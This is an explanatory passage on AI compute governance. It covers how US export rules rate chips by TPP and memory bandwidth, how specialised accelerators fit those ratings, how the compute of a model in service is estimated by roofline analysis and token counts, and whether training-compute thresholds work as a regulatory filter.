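A chip's manufacturer may not know its TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has manufacturers presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the upper tier unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this under the 2025 text was to estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die area by the transistor density that the manufacturing process allows. A 200-square-millimetre die on a process with 130 million transistors per square millimetre would have at most 26 billion, under the limit of 30 billion. This estimate is cautious because few designs fill the whole die so tightly.

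The performance thresholds appear unchanged since that February 2025 text. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security amended a date in a note to the entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes in a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. These changes concern remote access, the countries for which exporters need a licence, and the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption about chips from designers without approved or authorised status.

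### Limits on memory bandwidth

TPP does not include memory speed. The H20 fell outside the thresholds that covered the H100, and its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. This makes the H20 slightly faster at generating text for a single user, because reading the model's weights then usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21.

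The US government reacted in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia, according to the company, to get a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or the same speed of connection to other chips.

Exporters also need licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators, when they ship it separately. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the package. A hypothetical stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 7.3, more than three times the limit. The limit doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

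In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory in HBM and on graphics cards. If a chip is under both limits, officials consider an application to export it from the United States to China or Macau case by case, where they would otherwise presume a refusal. The chip still needs a licence, so commentators who describe these limits as the line below which a chip is exempt from export controls are mistaken.

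The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, that the buyer won't give military users access, and that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product. Shipments from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial.

The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, calculates their ratings. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 20,800, which is within 1% of the limit.

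Before export, an independent American laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims, although it can test just a sample from each batch. Running a fast program on a chip only establishes a lower limit on its peak performance. A chip that reaches 700 teraFLOP/s in a test could have a peak of 900. To establish an upper limit, the laboratory would also have to check the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, as in the H100 calculation above, and confirm that nobody can raise the clock speed or switch on disabled units after the sale.

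### H100-equivalents and whole data centres

The November 2026 rule applies TPP to data centres as well as chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres that share work count together. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies getting round limits on physical shipments by renting the chips remotely.

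According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had said it would not enforce. That earlier rule would have set national quotas, also measured in added-up TPP.

Writers often convert TPP figures to the more familiar "H100-equivalents" by dividing by the H100's rating, which turns 12 million TPP into 758. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, citing TechCrunch. If a customer ran 758 H100s for a year in BF16 at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Running them for two years, or in FP8, would put the total well over the threshold. A limit on capacity restricts how fast a customer can train a model, but not how many operations it can eventually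 perform.

Researchers use different measures to calculate H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues compared gaming GPUs with H100s by 8-bit speed, which usually gives about the same answer as TPP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. This ratio holds for chips about as efficient as the H100. If a facility's chips do twice as much arithmetic per watt, 10 megawatts supports about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

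Converting by memory bandwidth can give a completely different answer, as the table shows for five chips. The figures come from the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
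| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 0.38 | 80 (on the chip) | 24 |

Converting chips to H100-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP) is more informative for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, while converting by memory bandwidth is more informative for generating text with few users per chip. A total in H100-equivalents is hard to interpret if its author doesn't state which measure they used, especially when the total includes both GPUs and specialised chips.

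### Number formats in legal counts

TPP gives operations on longer numbers more weight, whereas the EU's rules for training compute count all operations equally.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. In BF16 the total is

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the developer uses FP8 and keeps the same utilisation, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵. The cluster's TPP is about 158 million in both cases. The developer would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after 29 days in BF16 and 15 days in FP8. In practice the gap would be smaller, because some parts of training don't speed up with shorter numbers and utilisation tends to fall.

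Which treatment is better depends on what the figure is for. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If that also holds for 8 bits, the FP8 run produces a more capable model, and the EU is right to give it a higher total. TPP measures how much arithmetic hardware a chip contains, which should not depend on the format a customer later chooses. The drawback is that, as developers move to shorter formats, they can train more capable models with the same TPP.

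A regulator checking an EU total from hardware records therefore has to know which number format the developer used, and when. If the run above had used BF16 for half its time and FP8 for the other half, the total would be 4.6 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues point out that ordinary utilisation readings can't distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit inference on the same chip.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, so a literal reading might exclude training that used integers. Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised the EU to write "operations" instead. The 2023 US executive order avoided the problem by covering "integer or floating-point operations".

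### BitNet and the coefficient of 0.16

Some models use numbers with so few bits that the arithmetic changes. In BitNet, each weight is a single bit that stands for +1 or −1. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such a model the usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, might become 0.16 × parameters × tokens.

The 0.16 comes from energy figures in the BitNet paper for a 30-billion-parameter model. A conventional 16-bit model uses 5.21 picojoules for multiplication and 2.45 for addition, a total of 7.66. BitNet uses 0.06 for multiplication and 0.14 for addition, a total of 0.20. The conventional model therefore uses about 38 times as much energy, and 6 ÷ 38.3 is 0.16.

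This is a ratio of energies, but the EU threshold is a number of operations, and an operation that uses a tenth of the energy is still one operation. Applying the ratio to 6, the coefficient for training, is also odd because Erben and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of BitNet's inference compute, for which the usual coefficient is 2.

If we count operations, one-bit weights reduce the training coefficient from 6 to about 4 operations per weight per token, but only on hardware that skips the unnecessary multiplications. An ordinary GPU still performs them, so its coefficient remains 6. In the forward pass, multiplying by +1 or −1 only determines whether to add or subtract, so each weight takes one operation per token instead of two. Passing the error back uses the same one-bit weights, so this step also takes one operation at best. Working out how to adjust the weights still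 takes two operations, because neither the error nor the layer's inputs are single bits.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, a coefficient of 6 gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold. A coefficient of 4 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴, slightly below it, and 0.16 gives 3.4 × 10²³, far below. In the same passage, Erben and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers calculate the operations they actually perform, which rules out a coefficient of 0.16.

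### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras make chips that hold a model's weights in SRAM, which is fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Groq's specifications for its first-generation chip list 750 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers and 188 trillion with 16-bit floating-point numbers. These speeds correspond to TPPs of 6,000 and about 3,000. The higher TPP counts, so the chip is in the upper tier.

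However, the total DRAM bandwidth of Groq's chip is zero, because the definition in the January 2026 rule includes only traffic between the processor and DRAM chips. It excludes the 80 terabytes per second that the chip can read from its own SRAM. A later version reads about 150 terabytes per second, roughly 30 times the H200's bandwidth. The limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second therefore does not restrict this kind of chip, even though the bureau presumably introduced it to restrict chips that are good at inference.

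TPP is still useful for first-generation chips because a large model needs many of them. Each chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs at least 305 chips, while a single H100 has enough memory to hold it. Together, the 305 chips have a TPP of 1.8 million, equal to about 116 H100s. A rule based on aggregate TPP would cover an installation of that size even though the bandwidth limit doesn't apply to any chip in it.

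Cerebras makes its WSE-3 chip out of almost an entire silicon wafer and advertises a speed of 125,000 teraFLOP/s. If that were a dense 16-bit figure, the TPP would be 2 million, and six chips would reach the 12-million limit for a data centre. But Cerebras promotes the chip's ability to skip zeros, so the figure may include skipped operations, which the rule doesn't count. If the dense speed were a tenth of the advertised one, the TPP would be 200,000, and it would take 60 chips to reach the limit. The chip needs a licence either way.

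Measured speeds show more clearly the effect of memory bandwidth, which the rating leaves out. In late 2024 Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that Cerebras's service generated 969 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B. That takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, less than the peak of one H100. But an H100 would need about a quarter of a second to read the model's 810 gigabytes of 16-bit weights once, even if they fitted in its memory.

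### Chips that compute in or beside memory

D-Matrix's chips do their arithmetic in or next to the memory cells, which saves much of the energy that other chips spend on moving data. The export rule explicitly covers such "in-memory processors". For its Corsair card, d-Matrix lists 2,400 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 9,600 with 4-bit numbers. The card's TPP is therefore 19,200 with 8-bit numbers and 38,400 with 4-bit numbers, whereas the H100's TPP doesn't vary with the format in this way.

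The rule also rates chips rather than cards. If a card held two identical chips, each would have a TPP of 19,200 in the 4-bit format, below the 21,000 limit, but the card as a whole would be far above it. Adding up TPP over a data centre avoids this problem.

TPP doesn't account for energy savings, which are the main attraction of the design. These savings matter to a verifier who estimates compute from electricity use, because a conversion based on H100s would underestimate it. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to state each chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP, so the agency can calculate operations per watt, but it sets no limit on that ratio.

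### Tensor-contraction processors

FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, builds its RNGD chip around tensor contraction, a generalisation of matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions. Some critics of FLOP-based ratings argue that one operation on such a chip is worth more than one on a GPU, which would make TPP a poor basis for comparison.

A chip that handles a three-dimensional array all at once performs the same number of operations as a GPU that first rearranges the array into a matrix. When an I × J × K array is combined with a K × L matrix by multiplying matching entries and adding over K, the result has I × J × L entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and K additions, so the total is 2 × I × J × K × L operations, whether or not the array is first rearranged into a matrix with I × J rows. The chip that handles the whole array at once may need to fetch each number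 from memory less often, which can raise its utilisation without changing what counts as an operation.

FuriosaAI rates its chip at 256 teraFLOP/s in BF16, 512 in FP8 and 1,024 trillion operations per second with 4-bit integers. The TPP is 4,096 in each case. Because this is below 4,800, the chip is in the upper tier if its logic area is at most 692 square millimetres and in the lower tier if it is larger. Neither TPP nor logic area measures energy efficiency. FuriosaAI says that tests by LG AI Research, a customer, found that the chip delivered 2.25 times the inference performance per watt of a GPU system.

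### Chips with a model fixed in silicon

Taalas makes the most specialised chips. It builds a particular model's weights into the circuits, so the chip never has to load them. The company claims that its first product generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that speed requires at least 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the longer number in each multiplication has 8 bits, the TPP is at least 2,200, but the peak could be much higher if the chip can serve several users at once.

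The total processing performance (TPP) formula may not fit Taalas's chips. TPP counts multiply-accumulate steps, but a circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be much simpler than a general multiplier, and Taalas could describe it as something other than a multiplier. The export rule covers application-specific chips, so the agency would probably want a rating. However, tokens per second are much easier to test than a theoretical number of multiplications.

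Even a correct TPP would exaggerate how useful the Taalas chip is to most buyers. An H100 can train a model, run any model that fits in its memory or simulate the weather. The Taalas chip can run only one model, with small adjustments, and can't train a new one from scratch. This helps a verifier, who can learn from the chip's design most of what its owner can do with it.

### One number or a model for each architecture

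Some compute-governance researchers think a single rating no longer works because of these designs. They propose a separate model for each type of chip, which would describe what limits its performance and how soon engineers might remove that limit. Each model would cover the chip's architecture, its design and manufacture, and how operators use it. The main limit might be utilisation for a GPU, the amount of SRAM for a Groq chip, and the supply of wafers with the right connections for a Cerebras chip.

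This is a sensible way to forecast how much AI compute the world will have. A forecaster can't, for instance, learn anything about chips without HBM from a trend in HBM bandwidth. The distinction is also becoming more important commercially, since Nvidia has paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. If AI tools make chip design faster, as Nvidia and others expect, specialised designs could become cheaper and more common.

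An exporter, however, must be able to work out whether its chip needs a licence before shipping it, and a court must be able to check the answer. Heim makes a similar case for training compute, arguing that it is a single quantity that developers can calculate cheaply and in advance, and that outsiders can potentially verify without learning a company's secrets. TPP has most of these advantages. If the agency used a different model for each architecture, it would first have to decide which type a chip belonged to, and makers would have reason to design hybrids that fell under the most lenient model. The agency would also have to predict how well future software will use the chip, which even the maker may not know.

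The H20 showed that a single number isn't enough, and officials have so far responded by adding a few more. Applicants under the January 2026 rule must report five figures for each chip: TPP, DRAM bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, the amount of memory in the package, and power consumption. Adding the bandwidth and capacity of on-chip memory would close the gap that Groq's chips expose. Exporters could take both figures from the chip's design, and officials wouldn't have to decide what kind of chip it was.

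## Estimating the compute of a model in service

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it does when running a trained model. The same chip may reach 70% of its peak while it processes users' prompts and less than 1% while it generates an answer for a single user. Estimating a service's compute therefore requires either knowing what slows the chips down or counting the work the service delivers.

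### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out the best speed a chip could reach on a given task. A chip can't do arithmetic faster than its peak speed, and it can't use numbers faster than its memory supplies them. So

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it moves from memory. The attainable speed rises with this number until it reaches the peak, then stays constant.

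An H100 has a peak FP8 speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can do 591 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. If a task does fewer operations per byte, the arithmetic units spend some of their time waiting for data. For Intel's Gaudi 2, which has a peak of 865 teraFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes per second, the threshold is 360 operations per byte.

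### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. It also stores some intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, in a KV cache, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. In the second phase, called decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

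With 8-bit weights, each weight takes up one byte, and the model does two operations with it per token. In the prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 2,000 tokens, which makes 4,000 operations per byte. This is far above 591, so arithmetic speed sets the limit. In decode, a chip serving one request uses each weight it reads for only one token, which makes two operations per byte.

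Take a model with 70 billion parameters in FP8, serving one request on an H100. The attainable speed in decode is

3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second × 2 operations per byte = 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

or about 0.3% of the peak. Each token takes 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so the chip can generate at most about 48 tokens per second. If Nvidia doubled the number of arithmetic units and left the memory alone, the limit would still be 48.

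### What batching changes

Operators raise these figures by batching, or generating tokens for many requests at the same time. The chip still reads each weight once per step but uses it for every request in the batch. The table applies the roofline model to the same 70-billion-parameter model and, for now, ignores the time spent reading the KV cache.

| Requests in the batch | Operations per byte | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
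|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3% | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | 32 | 5.4% | 770 | 48 |
| 64 | 128 | 22% | 3,100 | 48 |
| 296 | 592 | 100% | 14,100 | 48 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 100% | 14,100 | 28 |

Up to about 296 requests, extra users cost almost nothing. Beyond that, they have to share a fixed amount of arithmetic.

A single H100 cannot hold such a batch, however. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 70. In a model designed like Llama 3.1 70B, the KV cache needs about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number, so the remaining 10 gigabytes hold about 30,000 tokens, or 15 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The chip must also read this cache, along with the weights, at every step. With 15 conversations, it reads about 80 gigabytes per step and generates at most 630 tokens per second in total, running at 4.5% of its peak. Operators get more memory by spreading the model over several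 chips. Eight H100s have room for about 870 such conversations.

Batching doesn't raise the number of operations per byte of cache, because each conversation has its own cache. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for the Llama 3 design at 8 operations per byte of 16-bit cache, whatever the batch size. That limits a Gaudi 2 to 19.2 teraFLOP/s for this part of the work, about 2% of its peak. As conversations get longer, the chip spends more of its time on this slow part.

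Mixture-of-experts models also gain less from batching than dense models do. Different requests use different experts, so the chips read more of the weights as the batch grows, while each expert handles only a few tokens. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and a batch of 64 requests uses every expert at least once. In FP8, the chips then do 2 × 64 × 40 ÷ 600, or about 8.5, operations per byte of weights read, compared with 128 for a dense model.

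### Measured speeds of the Gaudi 2 and the H100

The roofline model gives an upper limit, and real chips can fall well short of it. Kim and colleagues at POSTECH and Naver Cloud timed FP8 matrix multiplications on both chips. In the table, "4K" means a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The last two rows of the table show a thin matrix, with one row for each request in the batch, multiplied by a square one, as is typical in decode. Speeds are in teraFLOP/s, with the share of peak in brackets.

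| Multiplication | Gaudi 2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1K square matrices | 368 (42.5%) | 218 (11.0%) |
| 4K square matrices | 817 (94.5%) | 1,168 (58.7%) |
| 8K square matrices | 742 (85.8%) | 1,085 (54.5%) |
| 64 rows by a 4K square | 253 (29%) | 134 (7%) |
| 8 rows by a 4K square | 35 (4%) | 17 (0.8%) |

The H100 is 1.4 times as fast as the Gaudi 2 on large matrices, less than the 2.3 times expected from their data sheets. The Gaudi 2 is faster on small and thin matrices, despite its lower peak and memory bandwidth. The roofline limit for the 64-row case is about 429 teraFLOP/s on the H100 and 307 on the Gaudi 2. The H100 reached less than a third of its limit, and the Gaudi 2 more than four-fifths. Kim and colleagues think this is because the Gaudi 2 has a few large matrix units, which need fewer inputs per cycle than the H100's many small ones. They can't be sure, because Nvidia hasn't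 published the details of the H100's design.

Software settings also affect a chip's speed. When Kim and colleagues multiplied 8K matrices on the H100 in FP8, the speed ranged from 396 to 1,388 teraFLOP/s, depending on how the program scaled the numbers and how precisely it added them up. A verifier who knew the chip, the number format and the size of the matrices could still misestimate the speed by a factor of 3.5.

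They then ran whole models. In prefill, the H100 was up to twice as fast as the Gaudi 2. For decode, they limited both chips to 400 watts, which they say barely affects this phase. With Llama 3.1 8B and a batch of 64, switching from BF16 to FP8 raised the Gaudi 2's output by about half and the H100's by less than a quarter. In FP8, the two chips generated text at similar speeds. The Gaudi 2's relative speed dropped on long sequences because it has no dedicated circuits for the exponentials that attention requires.

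One H100 equals 2.3 Gaudi 2s in peak speed, up to about two in prefill and roughly one in decode. An operator choosing between the chips would compare the ratio of their prices with the prefill and decode ratios, and the cost model in the same paper is meant for that comparison.

### Serving benchmarks with other kinds of chip

MLPerf Inference, the standard industry benchmark, measures how many tokens per second a system can produce while keeping users' waiting times within set limits. For Llama 2 70B, for example, 99% of requests must receive their first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at intervals of no more than 200 milliseconds. The version 6.0 results, published in April 2026, are of limited use for comparing designs. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Google didn't submit its newest TPU, Cerebras submitted nothing, and the participants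 chose very different configurations and models.

MLPerf submissions report only overall throughput, which hides the difference between the prefill and decode phases. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) times the two phases separately. It compares one Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, with a rack of 72 Groq cards, both running a small model, Llama 2 7B.

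| | One A100 | 72 Groq cards |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 5,760 |
| Prefill, best result (tokens per second) | 16,322 | 397 |
| Decode, one request (tokens per second) | 73–84 | 328–336 |
| Decode, 32 requests (tokens per second) | 553–2,144 | not possible |

For a single user, the Groq rack generated text about four times as fast as the A100. With more than four simultaneous requests, the A100 produced more in total, although its lead shrank as the texts got longer. The A100 was about 40 times as fast in prefill, partly because the software Groq supplied processed prompts one token at a time and could handle only one request at once.

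At 2 operations per parameter per token, the A100 reached about 70% of its peak in prefill and 0.4% in decode with one request. The Groq rack never exceeded 0.04%. The roofline model predicts the A100's speed much better than the Groq rack's. Its limit for the A100 in decode with one user is about 119 tokens per second, and the chip reached up to 84. Its limit for the Groq rack is more than 400,000, over a thousand times the measured speed. That limit assumes that all 72 cards read their memory at once, but a token must pass through the language model's layers in order, so many cards probably spend most of their time waiting for others. The roofline model gives a sound upper limit for any system, but it gives a useful estimate only when memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck.

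*The xPU-athalon* (2026) analyses eight platforms and finds Cerebras best for small batches, while Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU and SambaNova's chip do better when the aim is total output. It calculates that hosting Llama 3.1 70B takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the design, and that ignoring the time chips spend communicating changes the ranking. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports 36.3% utilisation for Google's TPU v6e on one inference workload and 16.9% for the A100. These figures are averages over the entries people happened to submit, so they reflect differences in software as well as hardware.

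*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compares eight TPU v6e chips with two H100s. By Google's and Nvidia's specifications, the TPUs have 3.7 times the peak 16-bit speed and about twice the memory bandwidth. With 1,024-token prompts, the two systems generated output at almost the same rate, 1,404 and 1,387 tokens per second. With 4,096-token prompts, the TPUs generated 66% more tokens per second than the H100s.

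Peak speeds can still reveal impossible results, and this benchmark seems to contain one. For prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token is 62 milliseconds on the TPUs and 99 on the H100s. If the model uses all 31 billion parameters for each token, prefill takes about 10¹⁵ operations. At their peak 16-bit speeds, the TPUs would need at least 135 milliseconds for this and the H100s at least 500. The servers must have skipped some of the work, perhaps by reusing the cache from an earlier prompt. A verifier can apply the same test to an operator's declared speeds.

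### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same chips do both prefill and decode, prefill slows decode. Suppose an H100 is generating text for several users with the 70-billion-parameter model when a new prompt of 8,000 tokens arrives. Prefill takes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, or a little over a second at half the chip's peak speed. During that time the other users receive no tokens, or receive them more slowly if the server processes the prompt in pieces. An operator who has promised quick responses must therefore leave some capacity idle.

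Many operators now run each phase on its own machines, which is called disaggregation. The prefill machines process the prompt and send the KV cache to the decode machines, which generate the answer without interruption. Each group can have the number of chips and the batch size that suit its phase. Usami and colleagues cite DistServe, a GPU system that used this method to serve substantially more requests within its time limits on the same hardware. Disaggregation also adds network traffic. The cache for the 8,000-token prompt is about 2.6 gigabytes and takes about 50 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit link.

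The gains can be larger if the two groups use different chips. Based on measurements by Usami and colleagues, a request with 1,600 input and 1,600 output tokens takes about 22 seconds on the A100 and 9 seconds on the Groq rack. If each system handles whole requests one at a time, together they complete about 570 an hour. If the A100 instead does the prefill and the Groq rack does the decode, each request takes about 5 seconds plus the time to move the cache. The rack can then finish nearly 740 requests an hour, 30% more, and the A100 is free almost all the time. An operator interested only in total output would use another method, such as batching requests on the A100.

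Software improvements quickly make an outside observer's ratio of tokens to chip-hours out of date. NVIDIA (2026) claims that its GB300 system produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second on one MLPerf test as the same hardware had six months earlier, and credits better software. With a gain that large, an observer who used the older ratio to estimate a service's output from its chip-hours would get little more than a third of the true figure.

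### Estimating compute from tokens

The hardware formula for training compute works badly for inference because utilisation varies widely. If a service runs on 10,000 H100s in FP8 for a day, it performs 1.7 × 10²² operations at 1% utilisation and 8.6 × 10²³ at 50%.

Counting tokens avoids this problem:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed.

The tokens include those in the prompts as well as the answers, since a prompt token needs the same pass through the model. Consider a hypothetical service that runs a model with 100 billion active parameters and processes a trillion tokens a day. It performs

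2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations per day,

and passes 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for training compute, in 50 days. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the service needs only 45 days to use as much compute as the training did.

The service performs 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on average. Delivering that in FP8 would take 1,170 H100s at peak speed, 11,700 at 10% utilisation or 117,000 at 1%. A verifier can calculate average utilisation from the operator's token and chip counts, then judge whether it is plausible for the model and batch sizes.

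### What the token formula omits

The most important omission is attention over long contexts. Kim and colleagues give the number of extra operations for each new token as

4 × context length × model width × number of layers.

Llama 3.1 70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, so each token in the context adds about 2.6 million operations to the processing of a new token. With a context of 10,000 tokens, attention adds 19% to the basic 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. It doubles the total at about 53,000 tokens and more than triples it at 128,000. Models that restrict attention to part of the context need fewer operations. A regulator using the token formula would therefore need to know the typical context length, which can be very long when a model works through documents or code.

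Speculative decoding also raises the true figure. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, rejecting some that never appear in the answer. If the large model processes five positions for every three tokens it finally produces, it does 67% more operations than the formula gives, plus those of the small model. The operator still benefits because the chip has unused arithmetic capacity during decode, so checking five positions takes hardly longer than generating one token.

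Several other practices affect the count:

- A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees.
- A service may generate several answers and return only the best.
- Separate models may screen each prompt and answer for dangerous content.
- If many prompts begin with the same text, the operator can keep its KV cache and skip that part of prefill, so the formula gives too high a figure.

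An operator can correct for all of these using its own logs, but an outsider usually can't and, for most commercial models, doesn't know the number of active parameters either.

### What a correct training count misses

Even if a developer counts its training compute exactly as its regulator requires, the total may be a poor indicator of what the model can do. Epoch AI, in a critique written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, says that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. At that time, a larger total fairly reliably meant a more capable model. Developers have since found ways to improve their models that use less compute.

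Epoch AI's main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% in its most thorough setting, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

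This comparison is uncertain because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o and OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures. The o1 model also writes much longer answers, so some of the improvement comes from extra inference compute with each use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides a better comparison because the same model was tested at the start and end of its reasoning training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Even here, the benefit depends on longer answers, and counts of training compute leave out the inference compute needed to produce them.

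Distillation also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its ability. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Access to tools can make a model more capable without any further training. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, makes Claude a much better programmer by letting it use external tools and databases.

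Tülu 405B shows how little compute some of these steps need. Erben and colleagues calculate the cost of the stage in which AllenAI trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and calculating the earlier version's probabilities takes another 2:

8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training the base model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80,000 times as much as the further training. Erben and colleagues report that this kind of training raised an overall score from 58.2 to 61.2, a gain they call marginal. They also warn that similar methods can greatly improve specific abilities, including ones that matter for risk.

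The example is weaker evidence against thresholds than the ratio suggests. The 5 × 10²⁰ figure excludes the compute used to write and grade the answers, as well as the earlier fine-tuning. The stage also improved a model that already had most of its abilities. Still, the example shows that a regulator can't ignore a training stage just because it used little compute. This stage came to about 0.001% of the total, far below the 20% that Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out of their detailed reports.

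There is better evidence that a little well-chosen training can greatly improve small models. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. But models of that size seem to improve mainly on the kind of problem they were trained for. Larger models are more flexible, which suggests that extensive pre-training is still necessary for broad ability.

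### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of training thresholds accept much of this. Heim argues that a threshold should trigger a closer look at a model but not by itself decide how the law treats it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the same case and adds that there must be a way to update the threshold. On this view, the regulator uses training compute to choose which models to test, and then relies on the tests.

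Heim's best argument is that the alternatives are worse at this job. A developer knows a model's planned compute before training starts and can take security precautions in time, but nobody can run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test without making it less capable in general. It is harder to cut training compute without losing capability, at least for a given training method. Heim says that other harms depend on how people use AI, and that the law should address them at the point of use.

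The two camps agree on some points, partly because they share members. Heim co-wrote both the Institute for Law & AI's article and the study by Erben and colleagues, and two of Heim's other co-authors on that study commented on Epoch AI's critique before it was published. Epoch AI says that compute is comparable across companies and can be audited, and that the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear in the models with the most compute.

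The filter argument is convincing for models that exceed the threshold but turn out to be harmless, since the only downside is an unnecessary evaluation. It is less convincing for capable models below the threshold, because nobody may ever test them. Erben and colleagues reply to critics that the European Commission can designate such models, but the Commission must first learn that a model exists and is unusually capable.

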